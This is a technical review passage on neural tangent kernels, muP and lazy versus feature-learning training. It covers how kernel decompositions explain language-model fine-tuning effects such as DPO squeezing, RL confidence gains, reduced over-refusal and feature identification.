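### Two kinds of infinite width

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, showed that whether a sufficiently wide network has a constant kernel depends on its parametrisation, the rule that sets how initial weights and learning rates change with width. The 2018 theorem of Jacot and colleagues therefore does not apply to every such network, though people often read it that way. Yang and Hu considered every rule in which these quantities scale as powers of the width n, and kept the rules that are stable and non-trivial. A rule is stable if activations and outputs do not grow without limit as n increases, and non-trivial if training changes the output at all.

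For a fully connected network, the exponents in the rule determine a single number, r. After a fixed number of training steps, the activations in the last hidden layer have moved by an amount of order n^(−r). Stability rules out negative values of r, which leaves two cases:

- **r = 0.** The features move by an amount that does not shrink with width, and no fixed kernel describes the training.
- **r > 0.** The movement of the features vanishes in the limit, and training becomes gradient descent with a fixed kernel.

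Yang and Hu call this the Dynamical Dichotomy. The result is not obvious, because a network can change its features and still follow a fixed kernel. A linear network with one hidden layer does so if only its first layer is trained. The theorem avoids such cases by assuming that the nonlinearity is tanh or a smooth version of ReLU. It also shows that none of these parametrisations has an infinite-width limit between the two, such as one given by adding second-order terms to the kernel equation.

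The result limits how much pretraining can help in the kernel regime. Suppose a developer pretrains an infinitely wide network in that regime, replaces its output layer and fine-tunes it on a new task. Yang and Hu prove that the outcome is no better than starting from random weights, even if fine-tuning updates every layer. If the developer keeps the old output layer, pretraining can still help, but only by giving the regression a different starting point. Language models gain far more than that from pretraining, so their pretraining cannot be close to the kernel limit. This is a problem for the theorem on wide transformer decoders, which treats pretraining as lazy.

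Yang and Hu also computed both limits for Word2Vec, an early method of learning word representations from text. In the kernel limit, the representations of American cities and states were essentially random, while in the feature-learning limit, cities were separated from states. The infinitely wide feature-learning network also did better on word analogies than both the kernel limit and finite-width networks.

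### How muP keeps features moving

Yang and Hu derived muP by requiring the largest update to every layer that keeps the network stable. The table compares muP with the NTK scaling, showing only how each quantity depends on the width n. The learning rates apply to the weights that actually multiply the activations.

| | Input layer | Hidden layers | Output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTK scaling: initial variance | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |
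| NTK scaling: learning rate | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |
| muP: initial variance | 1 | 1/n | 1/n² |
| muP: learning rate, plain gradient descent | n | 1 | 1/n |
| muP: learning rate, Adam | 1 | 1/n | 1/n |

To see what these rules do, take a hidden layer that computes h = Wx from n activations x of ordinary size. Let g be the gradient of the network's output with respect to h, and η_W the layer's learning rate. One step of plain gradient descent on this input gives:

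ΔW = −η_W · ℓ′ · g xᵀ

Δh = ΔW · x = −η_W · ℓ′ · (xᵀx) · g

The term xᵀx is a sum over n units, so it grows in proportion to n. The entries of g are about as large as the output weights, whose typical size is the square root of their variance. That is 1/√n under the NTK scaling and 1/n under muP. Each entry of h therefore moves by:

NTK scaling: (1/n) · n · (1/√n) = 1/√n

muP: 1 · n · (1/n) = 1

In the input layer, the size of the input does not depend on the width, so xᵀx stays constant. The movement in this layer is 1 · (1/√n) = 1/√n under the NTK scaling and n · (1/n) = 1 under muP.

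Training can change the output under either scaling. The change due to feature movement is a sum over n units of output weight times movement, which is n · (1/√n) · (1/√n) = 1 under the NTK scaling and n · (1/n) · 1 = 1 under muP. In the lazy network, many tiny movements add up because they all change the output in the same direction.

muP depends on the smaller output weights. With output weights of size 1/√n, a learning rate high enough to move the features would make the output grow like √n after a single step. The standard parametrisation, the default in software such as PyTorch, has this problem. Under plain gradient descent it is stable only with a learning rate of order 1/n, which puts it in the kernel regime too as the width goes to infinity.

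Suppose a developer widens a network from 256 units per layer to 16,384, a factor of 64. Under the NTK scaling, the features move √64 = 8 times less than they did in the small network, whereas under muP they move just as much.

Scale alone therefore does not make a language model lazy. Whether a fixed kernel can describe today's models depends on how developers scale the initial weights and learning rates.

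The theorem does not show that features change much in every run. A parametrisation counts as feature-learning if the features move by a constant amount for *some* choice of data, learning rate and number of steps. Even under muP, a short run at a low learning rate may barely move them, and the constant could be small. The dichotomy also concerns infinite-width limits, and at finite width a network's features can move a little while a fixed kernel remains a decent approximation. The 2020 classification covers fully connected networks, plain stochastic gradient descent and random initial weights. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends it to adaptive optimisers such as Adam, where an "operator" regime replaces the kernel regime.

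### Tuning small models to train large ones

muP also has a practical use. Developers can search for the best learning rate on a small model and apply it to a large one, which saves the cost of repeating the search at full size. This is called hyperparameter transfer, and it provides some indirect evidence about how learning changes with width.

*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) works out when tuning hyperparameters on a small network and reusing them on a large one is better than tuning the large one directly. Let aₙ be the gap in loss between the best network of width n and the best infinitely wide one, and let bₙ be the distance between their best hyperparameters. Using the small network's settings on the infinitely wide network raises the loss by an amount of order bₙ², because the loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum. Transfer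 is better than direct tuning if bₙ² shrinks faster than aₙ as n grows.

muP does not guarantee this. In one synthetic task, the best Adam learning rate for a two-layer network jumped abruptly at a width of 8,192, so settings tuned on narrower networks were clearly wrong for wider ones. In practice transfer usually works well, and Ghosh and colleagues looked for the reason in transformers modelled on Llama, a family of open language models. They split the fall in loss into a part due to a few dominant directions in each weight matrix and a remainder. The dominant part accounted for most of the fall and was almost the same at every width. The remainder improved as the networks got wider.

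One would expect this if the main part of learning did not fade with size. But Ghosh and colleagues measured losses, not features, so their result fits the feature-learning account without testing it directly.

### Lazy layers in deep transformers

Large language models are deep as well as wide. Each block of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, and with many blocks the sum can grow too large. One way to prevent this is to multiply each block's output by L^(−α), where L is the number of layers and α is between 0.5 and 1. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds that the choice of α determines whether individual layers become lazy.

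They call a layer lazy with respect to some of the weights before it if, as the network grows, updating those weights changes the layer by almost exactly what a linearised version would predict. A toy network with one unit per layer shows how this happens. Each block multiplies the running value h by two weights, u and v:

new h = h + L^(−α) · u · v · h

For the whole network to learn at a steady rate at any depth, each block should contribute a change of order 1/L. This requires each weight to move by an amount of order L^(α−1). The change from one block then has two parts:

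linear part: L^(−α) · L^(α−1) = L^(−1)

nonlinear part, from Δu · Δv: L^(−α) · L^(2(α−1)) = L^(α−2)

The ratio of the nonlinear part to the linear part is L^(α−1). At α = 0.5 this ratio is 1/√L, so a 64-fold increase in depth, from 2 layers to 128, reduces it by a factor of eight. At α = 1 the ratio does not depend on depth. Dey and colleagues call the α = 1 rule CompleteP because, under it, every layer keeps learning in a way that its linearisation cannot describe.

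The rules were compared in language models with about 1.5 billion weights, not counting the embeddings that convert tokens to vectors and back. The muP baseline adjusts for width but not for depth.

| | muP | α = 0.5 | α = 1 (CompleteP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers: validation loss | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| 32 layers: compute saved relative to muP | – | −19.6% | 11.8% |
| 179 layers: validation loss | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |
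| 179 layers: compute saved relative to muP | – | −23.7% | 34.4% |

The 32-layer shape was the best for this model size, so 11.8% is the more realistic saving. CompleteP was also the only rule that kept the best learning rate the same from 2 layers to 128. Earlier work had claimed this was impossible.

Dey and colleagues attribute the savings over muP to its hyperparameters rather than to lazy layers. Without a correction for depth, muP's hyperparameters become increasingly unsuitable as layers are added. The comparison with α = 0.5 is better evidence about laziness, since that rule makes blocks lazy and did worst at both depths. However, its best learning rate also shifts with depth, so poor tuning may again explain part of its higher loss. Lazy blocks also don't necessarily make the whole network lazy. With α = 0.5, the running vector still changes by a constant amount over training, so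 a fixed kernel would not describe these models either.

Simon and colleagues write that researchers now widely accept feature learning at infinite width, and that the NTK limit is probably not the right one to study. For depth, they consider it unclear which of the two limits matters more.

### How much data networks and kernels need

If feature learning helps networks, they should outperform their own kernels, and the gap should widen with more data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) tested this in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* by training a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in small images. For the same task, they also trained two kernels derived from the network, the empirical NTK at the random initial weights and the infinite-width NTK.

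They compared how quickly the test error fell with more data. If the error is proportional to m^(−β), where m is the number of training examples, a larger β means the error falls faster. The last column follows from β.

| | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | about 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | about 26 times as much |
| Empirical NTK at initialisation | 0.185 | about 42 times as much |

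Comparing exponents is more informative than comparing accuracy at one dataset size, because a kernel can look nearly as good as the network when the dataset is small. The network's advantage persisted at widths from 16 to 1,024 and under several changes to the optimiser. It shrank when Vyas and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold (exponent 0.262) and grew when they tripled it (exponent 0.333). This is consistent with the view that networks trained at lower learning rates behave more like kernels.

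They deliberately used the NTK scaling, under which a network must approach its kernel as it gets wider. As they widened the networks, test performance first improved, then fell towards that of the infinite-width kernel at very large widths. In Yang and Hu's experiments with muP, by contrast, the infinite-width limit outperformed the finite networks, which kept getting closer to it as they got wider.

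The experiment most relevant to fine-tuning used kernels from partly trained networks. Vyas and colleagues trained the network on 16,000 or 64,000 images, froze its kernel, and fitted that kernel to datasets of different sizes. The exponents for how fast error fell with more data were 0.103 and 0.097, lower even than for the kernel at initialisation, although the trained kernels were more accurate in absolute terms. Their error probably fell slowly because they already captured most of what could be learned from those images, and a frozen kernel cannot learn new features from additional data.

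Vyas and colleagues instead took the kernel from a network that had been trained on a set of images and refitted it to the same images. The refitted kernel nearly matched the network. So a kernel can describe what a network has learned, but only after training has finished, which means it can't be used to forecast what the network will learn.

These 2022 results cover two-class image problems and no language models. Later theory has explained part of the gap. Simon and colleagues review proofs that nonlinear networks need fewer examples than kernels when the answer depends on only a few directions in the input, because the networks can find and concentrate on those directions. Malladi and colleagues' results on MRPC show a similar pattern in fine-tuning, though only on a small scale, with the kernel falling further behind as the amount of data increased.

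### A car detector at initialisation

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features*, an Alignment Forum post that draws on Yang and Hu's work, presents a simpler form of the same argument to AI safety researchers. It applies the argument to both the NTK and a related limit that treats wide networks as Gaussian processes. A network in the kernel limit can use a car detector only if its random initial weights already contain one, which is extremely unlikely for anything so complex. If intermediate features never adapt, learning one task also cannot provide useful features for the next.

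In the comments, johnswentworth objected that interpretability researchers often study linear combinations of neurons, and that a combination might change even if no single neuron does. The post's author replied that most combinations would not change noticeably, but agreed that some would, such as the one weighted by the output's gradient with respect to each neuron. The NTK scaling calculation above shows why, since n movements of size 1/√n add up when they all point the right way. A linear probe's reading can therefore shift even in a truly lazy network if the probe lies along such a direction.

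The author also no longer claims that kernel models cannot transfer anything. Earlier training changes where the regression starts, and this affects which of the many possible solutions it finds. But this transfer is very limited. Training on one task that involves eyes helps with another only if eyes are related to the output in the same way in both. If the relationship is reversed, the earlier training makes performance on the second task worse.

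johnswentworth asked for experimental evidence, and the author pointed to a study of finite networks and their empirical kernels. The kernels' accuracy was 0.5% lower on handwritten digits, 13% lower on CIFAR and 18% lower on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Widening the networks narrowed the gap without closing it. After this, johnswentworth moved moderately towards the author's view, and asked whether feature learning should then disappear as networks grow. The author answered that developers usually increase depth along with width, and that the kernel limit applies only if the ratio of depth to width goes to zero. muP gives a more general answer, because it keeps features moving even when width alone increases.

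Another commenter asked whether fine-tuning could be modelled as movement in the tangent space around the pretrained network, and someone replied that it could. This is the main reply to the case against a fixed kernel. The argument about car detectors applies to random weights, but a pretrained model already has its car detectors. Someone can accept everything Yang and Hu proved about training from scratch and still hold that fine-tuning is lazy, so ruling out a fixed kernel for fine-tuning requires evidence from fine-tuning.

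### Linearising a model after fine-tuning

Some of that evidence comes from task arithmetic, which edits a model by adding or subtracting task vectors. A task vector is the model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Adding the vectors for several tasks to the pretrained weights often gives a model that can do all of them, and subtracting a task's vector can make the model forget that task. This would be easy to explain if the model's output changed linearly with its weights during fine-tuning.

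Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the explanation on CLIP, a vision-language model trained to match images with captions. They fine-tuned three versions on eight image-classification tasks, including car models, satellite images and traffic signs. They put the fine-tuned weights into the linearised model, as Malladi and colleagues had done with RoBERTa. For all three versions, the linearised model was significantly less accurate on single tasks than the fine-tuned model.

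The loss was also clear when they added all eight task vectors together. The table shows average accuracy across the tasks, in per cent.

| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
| Same procedure, linearised afterwards | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Linearised before fine-tuning | 76.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 |

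Linearising afterwards preserved 38%, 48% and 52% of the improvement over the pretrained model. Only the largest model would pass Malladi and colleagues' lenient threshold of half. The fine-tuning was not aggressive, with 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001.

The bottom row makes the case against a fixed kernel less clear. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues linearised the model before training it, which amounts to fitting a fixed kernel. This closed most of the gap on single tasks and worked better than ordinary fine-tuning for adding tasks together. It also worked better for forgetting. In the smallest model, subtracting a task vector reduced accuracy on the unwanted task to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, while accuracy on a control task fell by about the same amount in both cases.

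So the pretrained kernel contained enough to learn these tasks, but it did not describe what ordinary fine-tuning did. This difference matters for a safety forecast because two models can reach similar accuracy on the training task and behave differently on untested prompts. A developer who wants a predictable model could train the linearised version, using roughly twice the computation and memory. But that would change the training method, and it would not help predict the behaviour of models that others have fine-tuned in the usual way.

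The gap between ordinary and linearised models narrowed as CLIP got larger, which favours the lazy view. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that each weight has to change less to fit the data when there are more of them. Three models are too few to establish how this trend continues, and muP shows that the number of weights alone does not determine whether training is lazy. But current language models are hundreds or thousands of times larger than these CLIP models, so the CLIP results may overstate how nonlinear their fine-tuning is.

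Research on task arithmetic still uses the linear approximation. In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) ask why task vectors interfere with each other so little. Under linearisation, the task vector for task B does not change the outputs on task A if it is orthogonal to the gradient for every input in task A. The researchers prove that this orthogonality holds when the two tasks rely on separate internal features, and they propose a training penalty that makes the columns of each weight update orthogonal. The penalty improved several task-arithmetic methods.

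The proof assumes linearity, which did not hold under ordinary fine-tuning in the CLIP experiments, so the practical gains are better evidence for the penalty than for the theory. Liu and colleagues also report that the columns of the weight matrices in a pretrained CLIP model are nearly at right angles to each other. This is weak support, since random vectors with many entries are nearly at right angles too.

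### What pretraining leaves for fine-tuning

Whether fine-tuning is lazy or rich may depend on what pretraining has done to the weights. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) solved this problem exactly for diagonal linear networks in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. In these very simple models, the coefficient of each input feature is the product of a first-layer weight and a second-layer weight, with separate pairs of weights for positive and negative coefficients. They can still train in either the lazy regime, which spreads a solution over many features, or the rich regime, which favours a solution that uses only a few.

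In the theory, the developer pretrains the network, keeps the first layer, resets the second layer to a chosen scale γ and fine-tunes on a new task. Many sets of coefficients fit the new data, and gradient descent picks the set with the lowest total penalty. The penalty on each feature depends on a quantity k:

√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β_pre/c)²)) + γ²

Here c is the overall scale of the initial weights before pretraining, β_pre is the coefficient that pretraining gave the feature, and λ is the balance between the layers, which ranges from −1 when the second layer starts out much larger to 1 when the first layer starts out much larger. If the new coefficient β is small compared with √k, the penalty is approximately β²/(2√k), which is lazy behaviour. If β is large compared with √k, the penalty grows roughly in proportion to the size of β, which is rich behaviour.

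In a simple case, with balanced layers (λ = 0), a very small c and a second layer reset to zero, √k is 2|β_pre|. Fine-tuning is then lazy for a feature that pretraining made strong and the new task needs only a little of. It is rich for a feature that pretraining left unused, where √k is close to zero. One run can therefore be lazy for some features and rich for others, which neither side of the debate usually allows for.

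A very large c or γ makes fine-tuning lazy for all features and prevents it from benefiting from pretraining. As λ approaches −1, with γ near zero, fine-tuning becomes rich but again does not use the pretrained features. Anguita and colleagues prove that a network cannot both make full use of its pretrained features and have the strongest possible bias toward solutions with few features, although it can do both to some degree.

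They tested the theory by pretraining a ResNet-18 image network on 98 classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuning it on the remaining two, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the early layers improved performance after fine-tuning, and starting with larger weights throughout made it worse. In the runs that did better, fine-tuning compressed the network's representation but kept it aligned with the pretrained one, so the features changed without being learned from scratch. Individual settings did not always rank in a consistent order. The only transformers they tested were small ones trained on modular addition.

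The reply that feature learning belongs to pretraining is therefore only partly right. Strong pretrained features make lazy fine-tuning more likely, but rich pretraining does not guarantee it, and some feature learning during fine-tuning can improve the result. If language models behave similarly, a fixed kernel should work best for behaviour that slightly reweights something the model already represents strongly, such as whether a request is harmful, and worst for behaviour that requires a feature pretraining barely developed. However, the theory does not carry over directly, because developers usually keep a language model's output layer when they fine-tune it.

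Not all researchers who consider feature learning essential think it rules out kernels for fine-tuning. Simon and colleagues reject the NTK limit as a model of training from scratch, but they cite recent evidence from Malladi and colleagues and from Ren and Sutherland that language models are nearly linear during fine-tuning. However, Ren and Sutherland's formula lets the kernel change over time, so it supports linearity only from step to step and not a fixed kernel for the whole run.

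## The case for recomputing the kernel as weights change

A kernel recomputed at the current weights describes the next small training step whether or not the model's features are changing, so a kernel can be informative without staying constant. Researchers who take this view use the recomputed kernel to explain what individual training steps do, and they don't have to settle how much fine-tuning changes the features.

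### How learning one response changes another

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of a training step into three factors. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z(x) into probabilities π(x). Let J(x) be the matrix of gradients at input x, with one row for each logit. Suppose the model takes one gradient step on input x′, where the correct next token is y. Then:

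Δθ = −η · J(x′)ᵀ · G(x′), where G(x′) = π(x′) − e_y

Δz(x) ≈ J(x) · Δθ = −η · K(x, x′) · G(x′), where K(x, x′) = J(x) · J(x′)ᵀ

Δ log π(x) ≈ A(x) · Δz(x), where A(x) = I − 1π(x)ᵀ

Here e_y has a 1 at the correct token and 0 everywhere else, and 1 is a column of ones. Together these steps give:

Δ log π(x) = −η · A(x) · K(x, x′) · G(x′) + O(η²‖J(x′)‖²)

G is the gap between the model's prediction and the target, so it sets the direction and strength of the step. K is the empirical NTK, now a matrix because there are many outputs, and it determines how training on x′ affects the logits at x. The softmax term A subtracts the probability-weighted average change in the logits, because probabilities must still add up to one. The last term is the error from ignoring curvature. Halving the learning rate halves the main term but cuts the error to about a quarter. The derivation assumes plain gradient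 descent, so Adam again needs a different kernel.

The effect of training on a whole response is the sum of the effects of training on its tokens. Each token can be treated as a separate prediction because, during supervised training, the model predicts it from the dataset's earlier tokens rather than from tokens the model generated. The kernel then depends on the responses as well as the prompts, so it can describe how learning one answer changes the probability of another answer to the same question. The kernel's two inputs can also come from different tasks, as in kernel studies of subliminal learning.

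Ren and Sutherland tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion weights. They trained on 5,000 examples and tracked the probabilities of many kinds of response for 500 of the prompts. During supervised fine-tuning, the probability of the training answer rose steadily. Rephrasings of it became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, while scrambled words became less likely throughout. The preferred answer to a different training question also kept getting more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is why fine-tuned models sometimes hallucinate by answering one question with material from another.

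### Pushing down an unlikely response

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. For DPO, the decomposition has two kernel terms with opposite signs, one for each response. The rejected response reverses the usual gradient, which can affect every other response in surprising ways.

The simplest case has fixed features φ(x) and trains only the output layer. The kernel of x with itself is then ‖φ(x)‖² times the identity matrix. With c = η‖φ(x)‖², pushing down token y changes the logits as follows:

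Δz_y = −c(1 − π_y)

Δz_i = c · π_i for every other token i

Each of the other logits rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so the most likely of these tokens gets the largest increase. After the softmax, tokens whose logits rose by less than the average lose probability. The table shows this for four tokens with c = 1, a large step that makes the effect easy to see.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
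|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 80.3% | 59.5% |
| B | 20% | 13.9% | 28.0% |
| C | 9% | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Lowering D's probability frees less than one percentage point, but A gains more than ten, mostly from B and C. Lowering A's probability instead spreads what it loses over the other tokens. Ren and Sutherland call the first result the squeezing effect. They prove that the most likely token other than the rejected one always gains probability, and show that the remaining tokens tend to lose more when the rejected token was already unlikely or the distribution was sharply peaked.

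This matters for off-policy DPO, which uses a fixed dataset of responses that the model might rarely produce. In the experiments, even the preferred response eventually became less likely, while the total log-probability of the most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred response from −130 to −90. The most likely tokens need not form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland link this concentration of probability to the repeated phrases that models sometimes produce after DPO.

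As a remedy, they also tried including the rejected responses in SFT, so that these responses were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Before DPO, this made a Qwen1.5-1.8B model slightly worse, and it won 47% of comparisons against the ordinary procedure. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% judged by Claude. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in vision-language models to the same cause, an oversized loss gradient from rejected responses that are already easy to reject, and proposes damping that gradient directly.

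The proof covers only a softmax layer on fixed features and leaves out the opposing effect of a preferred response. Squeezing therefore comes from the A and G terms of the decomposition and would occur even if the kernel never changed. This shows that the decomposition is useful, but it is not evidence that the kernel needs to be recomputed.

### Reinforcement learning and confidence

Ren and Sutherland did not extend their analysis directly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, because in that setting the model trains on its own responses. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) handles this by averaging over the responses the model would currently produce, each weighted by its reward. The result again describes a single step, with an error proportional to the square of the learning rate.

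Tomihari then splits the kernel into two parts. If φ is the model's final feature vector, J_φ its gradient matrix and W the output matrix:

K(x, x′) = (φ(x) · φ(x′)) · I + W · J_φ(x) · J_φ(x′)ᵀ · Wᵀ

The first part has the same form as the kernel in the squeezing example and depends only on how similar the two feature vectors are. Across different prompts and responses, their cosine similarity averaged 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, and it was never negative. When the similarity is positive, rewarding a sampled token raises that token's log-probability more than any other's, whatever the context. Tomihari argues that this makes the model more confident in what it already tends to produce.

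A token with probability π_i gets a push of 1 − π_i when the model samples it and −π_i when it doesn't. If all responses earned the same reward, these pushes would average to zero. A systematic rise in confidence therefore has to come from differences in reward, for example if likely responses also tend to score well.

Confidence rose when Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, using scores from a separate reward model. The entropy of the first token, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, fell throughout training, and the responses became less diverse. The entropy was 1.52 after one epoch on high-reward examples and 2.44 after one epoch on low-reward examples. These rewards were general quality scores, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

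Tomihari also used the second part of the kernel, which contains W, to design a method that trains W alone before training the full model. Training W alone hardly raised the reward, but it led to a larger gain in the first epoch of full training. This result is weaker support for the theory, since the method adds a stage of training and Tomihari did not measure whether the kernel improved as intended. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* uses the decomposition to identify tokens in wrong answers that GRPO should not penalise. The resulting method raised average scores on mathematics benchmarks for several Qwen2.5 models.

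### Reducing over-refusal

Over-refusal is a more direct safety application. When a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, the kernel K determines how far the refusals spread to harmless requests that sound harmful, such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* measured the kernel between harmful and harmful-sounding prompts, using 25 of each. The kernel was large before safety training and stayed fairly stable throughout it. The proposed remedy is therefore to change the kernel before ordinary safety training begins. A preliminary stage pushes apart the model's internal activations for the two kinds of prompt, updating only the layers up to the middle of the network. This stage substantially reduced the kernel between the two kinds.

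The table compares three procedures. The first is safety training alone, the second adds harmful-sounding prompts to the safety-training data, and the third uses those prompts in the preliminary stage. OR-Bench is a set of harmless requests that none of the procedures trained on.

| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench requests answered: safety training alone | 72% | 34% | 59% |
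| OR-Bench requests answered: prompts added to the data | 69% | 53% | 59% |
| OR-Bench requests answered: preliminary stage | 83% | 71% | 85% |
| Safe responses to harmful prompts: safety training alone | 72% | 95% | 93% |
| Safe responses to harmful prompts: preliminary stage | 81% | 94% | 91% |

The improvement is large and reduces safety only a little. The models lose some general ability. LLaMA-3-8B fell from 45% to 39% on a science quiz, and an AI judge chose the new responses of the two larger models only about 46% of the time. Methods that edit activations directly sometimes matched or slightly beat the preliminary stage on OR-Bench, though one of them damaged the Qwen models' response quality much more.

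It is less clear whether the smaller kernel caused the improvement. The preliminary stage also made the activations easier to tell apart, which could reduce over-refusal in other ways. The theory shows only that separating the activations lowers an upper bound on the kernel, and it assumes the gradients are locally a linear function of the activations. The analysis covers only the first token of the reply, and it measures the kernel's size but not its direction. Still, this is a good example of using a kernel measurement to find an intervention that worked.

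### Features in the current kernel

A recomputed kernel can also help researchers find out what a network has learned. Each of its leading eigenvectors gives one number per example in a dataset, as a feature does. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) tested whether these eigenvectors match features that researchers can identify independently.

The first test used a small network with one hidden layer that learned to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. Earlier work had established that such a network represents a and b as sine and cosine waves, then combines them into waves in a + b and a − b. There are 28 waves for each of a, b, a + b and a − b.

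After training, the kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply in two places, each at the end of a block of 56 eigenvectors, enough for two families of waves. The first block matched the waves in a and b, and the second matched those in a + b and a − b. On a scale where 28 is a perfect match, the first block scored 27.5 for the waves in a and the second scored 26.5 for the waves in a + b, compared with about 1.8 for random vectors.

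A one-layer transformer learns the same task with only a few frequencies, which depend on the random starting weights. The run that Lin reports had two. Kernels computed separately for different weight matrices recovered the corresponding waves almost perfectly, scoring 3.86 to 3.97 out of 4, while random vectors scored at most 0.16.

The third test used Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, on 1,024 short passages from children's stories. Lin took the 25 leading eigenvectors at each layer and checked them against 14 grammatical features of the word the model predicted next. The baseline used the same number of directions per layer from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. The scores below are the chance that a passage with the feature ranks above one without it, so random guessing would score 0.5.

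| Predicted word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best PCA direction |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel did better than PCA on 13 of the 14 features, by 0.03 on average across all 14. Lin chose each best direction on half of the passages and scored it on the other half, which guards against chance matches. But PCA used the activations in the model's running vector, while the kernel was built from the weights of the feed-forward layers and so also reflects activations inside those layers. This difference may explain part of the kernel's advantage. The features are also simple, and nobody has yet shown that changing the model along these eigenvectors changes its behaviour, so it is too early to expect the method to find something like a hidden backdoor.

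These findings may seem to contradict the case against a fixed kernel. If a kernel cannot learn features, how can features appear in it? The answer is clearest for the output matrix, whose contribution to the kernel is:

K(x, x′) = (r(x) · r(x′)) · I

Here r(x) is the final activation vector. When training changes r so that it represents a new feature, the feature appears in this inner product. Lin shows that the same holds for earlier layers, where the kernel combines the activations entering a layer with the gradients of everything after it. The kernel at the trained weights therefore reflects features that the network has already learned. The initial kernel lacks these features, and training with that kernel held fixed would not have produced them. The learned features in the final kernel explain why Vyas and colleagues could use it to nearly match the trained network.

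In the modular-addition network, the kernel's leading directions matched the waves in a + b only slightly at the start of training. The match grew during training, fastest around the point where the network began to generalise to unseen sums. The leading directions must therefore have changed, so no fixed kernel could describe this run. However, the waves in a and in b were already in the kernel before training, because its first-layer part is zero unless two inputs share a number in the same position. A pattern in the kernel can therefore come from the format of the data, so researchers should check whether it was present at initialisation before calling it a learned feature.

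### From single steps to a whole run

Adding up the steps gives an account of a complete fine-tuning run:

log π_T(x) − log π₀(x) ≈ −η · Σ A_t(x) · K_t(x, x′_t) · G_t(x′_t)

The sum runs over steps t from 0 to T − 1, and x′_t is the training input at step t. Each step adds an error of order η². A run of fixed total training time needs about 1/η steps, so the total error is of order η if the gradients and curvature stay bounded. The sum can therefore be accurate even when the features change completely.

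A developer can calculate every K_t in the sum only once training has finished, when they can also test the model. The sum may still explain why the model behaves as it does and which training examples were responsible, but predicting that behaviour in advance requires an assumption about how the kernel will change.

Researchers who extend the analysis from single training steps to whole training runs do make assumptions about how stable the kernel is, though they usually state them. Ren and Sutherland say that a constant kernel may be too strong an assumption for language models, and they assume only that the *relative* influence of a training example on other inputs stays fairly stable. They computed the kernel directly in a small network trained on handwritten digits and found that its size changed a great deal, while the ranking of influences mostly stayed the same.

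For language models, the direct calculation was too expensive. They instead estimated a lower bound on the kernel's size from the observed changes in log-probability:

‖Δ log π(x)‖² / (‖A(x)‖² · ‖G(x′)‖²) ≤ η²‖K(x, x′)‖²

This lower bound on the kernel was fairly stable, but that is weak evidence that the kernel itself was stable. The kernel could be much larger than the bound, and could change without the bound changing. The bound is also calculated from the same output changes that the theory is meant to explain. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) nevertheless cites the assumption of a stable kernel as validated for language-model fine-tuning.

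The assumption also leaves part of the SFT result unexplained. Ren and Sutherland attribute the rise and later fall in the probability of the rephrased answers to a shrinking G, which weakens the indirect upward pull until the downward pressure exceeds it. But if G only shrank, with A and K unchanged, every effect of a given example would shrink by the same factor and none would change sign. Something else must have changed, such as the direction of G, the balance between examples, or the kernel. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

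*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) makes a stronger assumption, which it defines formally. It reports that the kernel changes during language-model fine-tuning but that its direction is remarkably stable. In the simplest version, the kernel is fixed except for its overall size, so K_t = c(t) · K₀, where c(t) is a positive number. Training then follows the same path as with the initial kernel, only faster or slower, and the initial kernel can be used to choose training data for the whole run. The assumption fails for the modular-addition network, where the leading directions changed.

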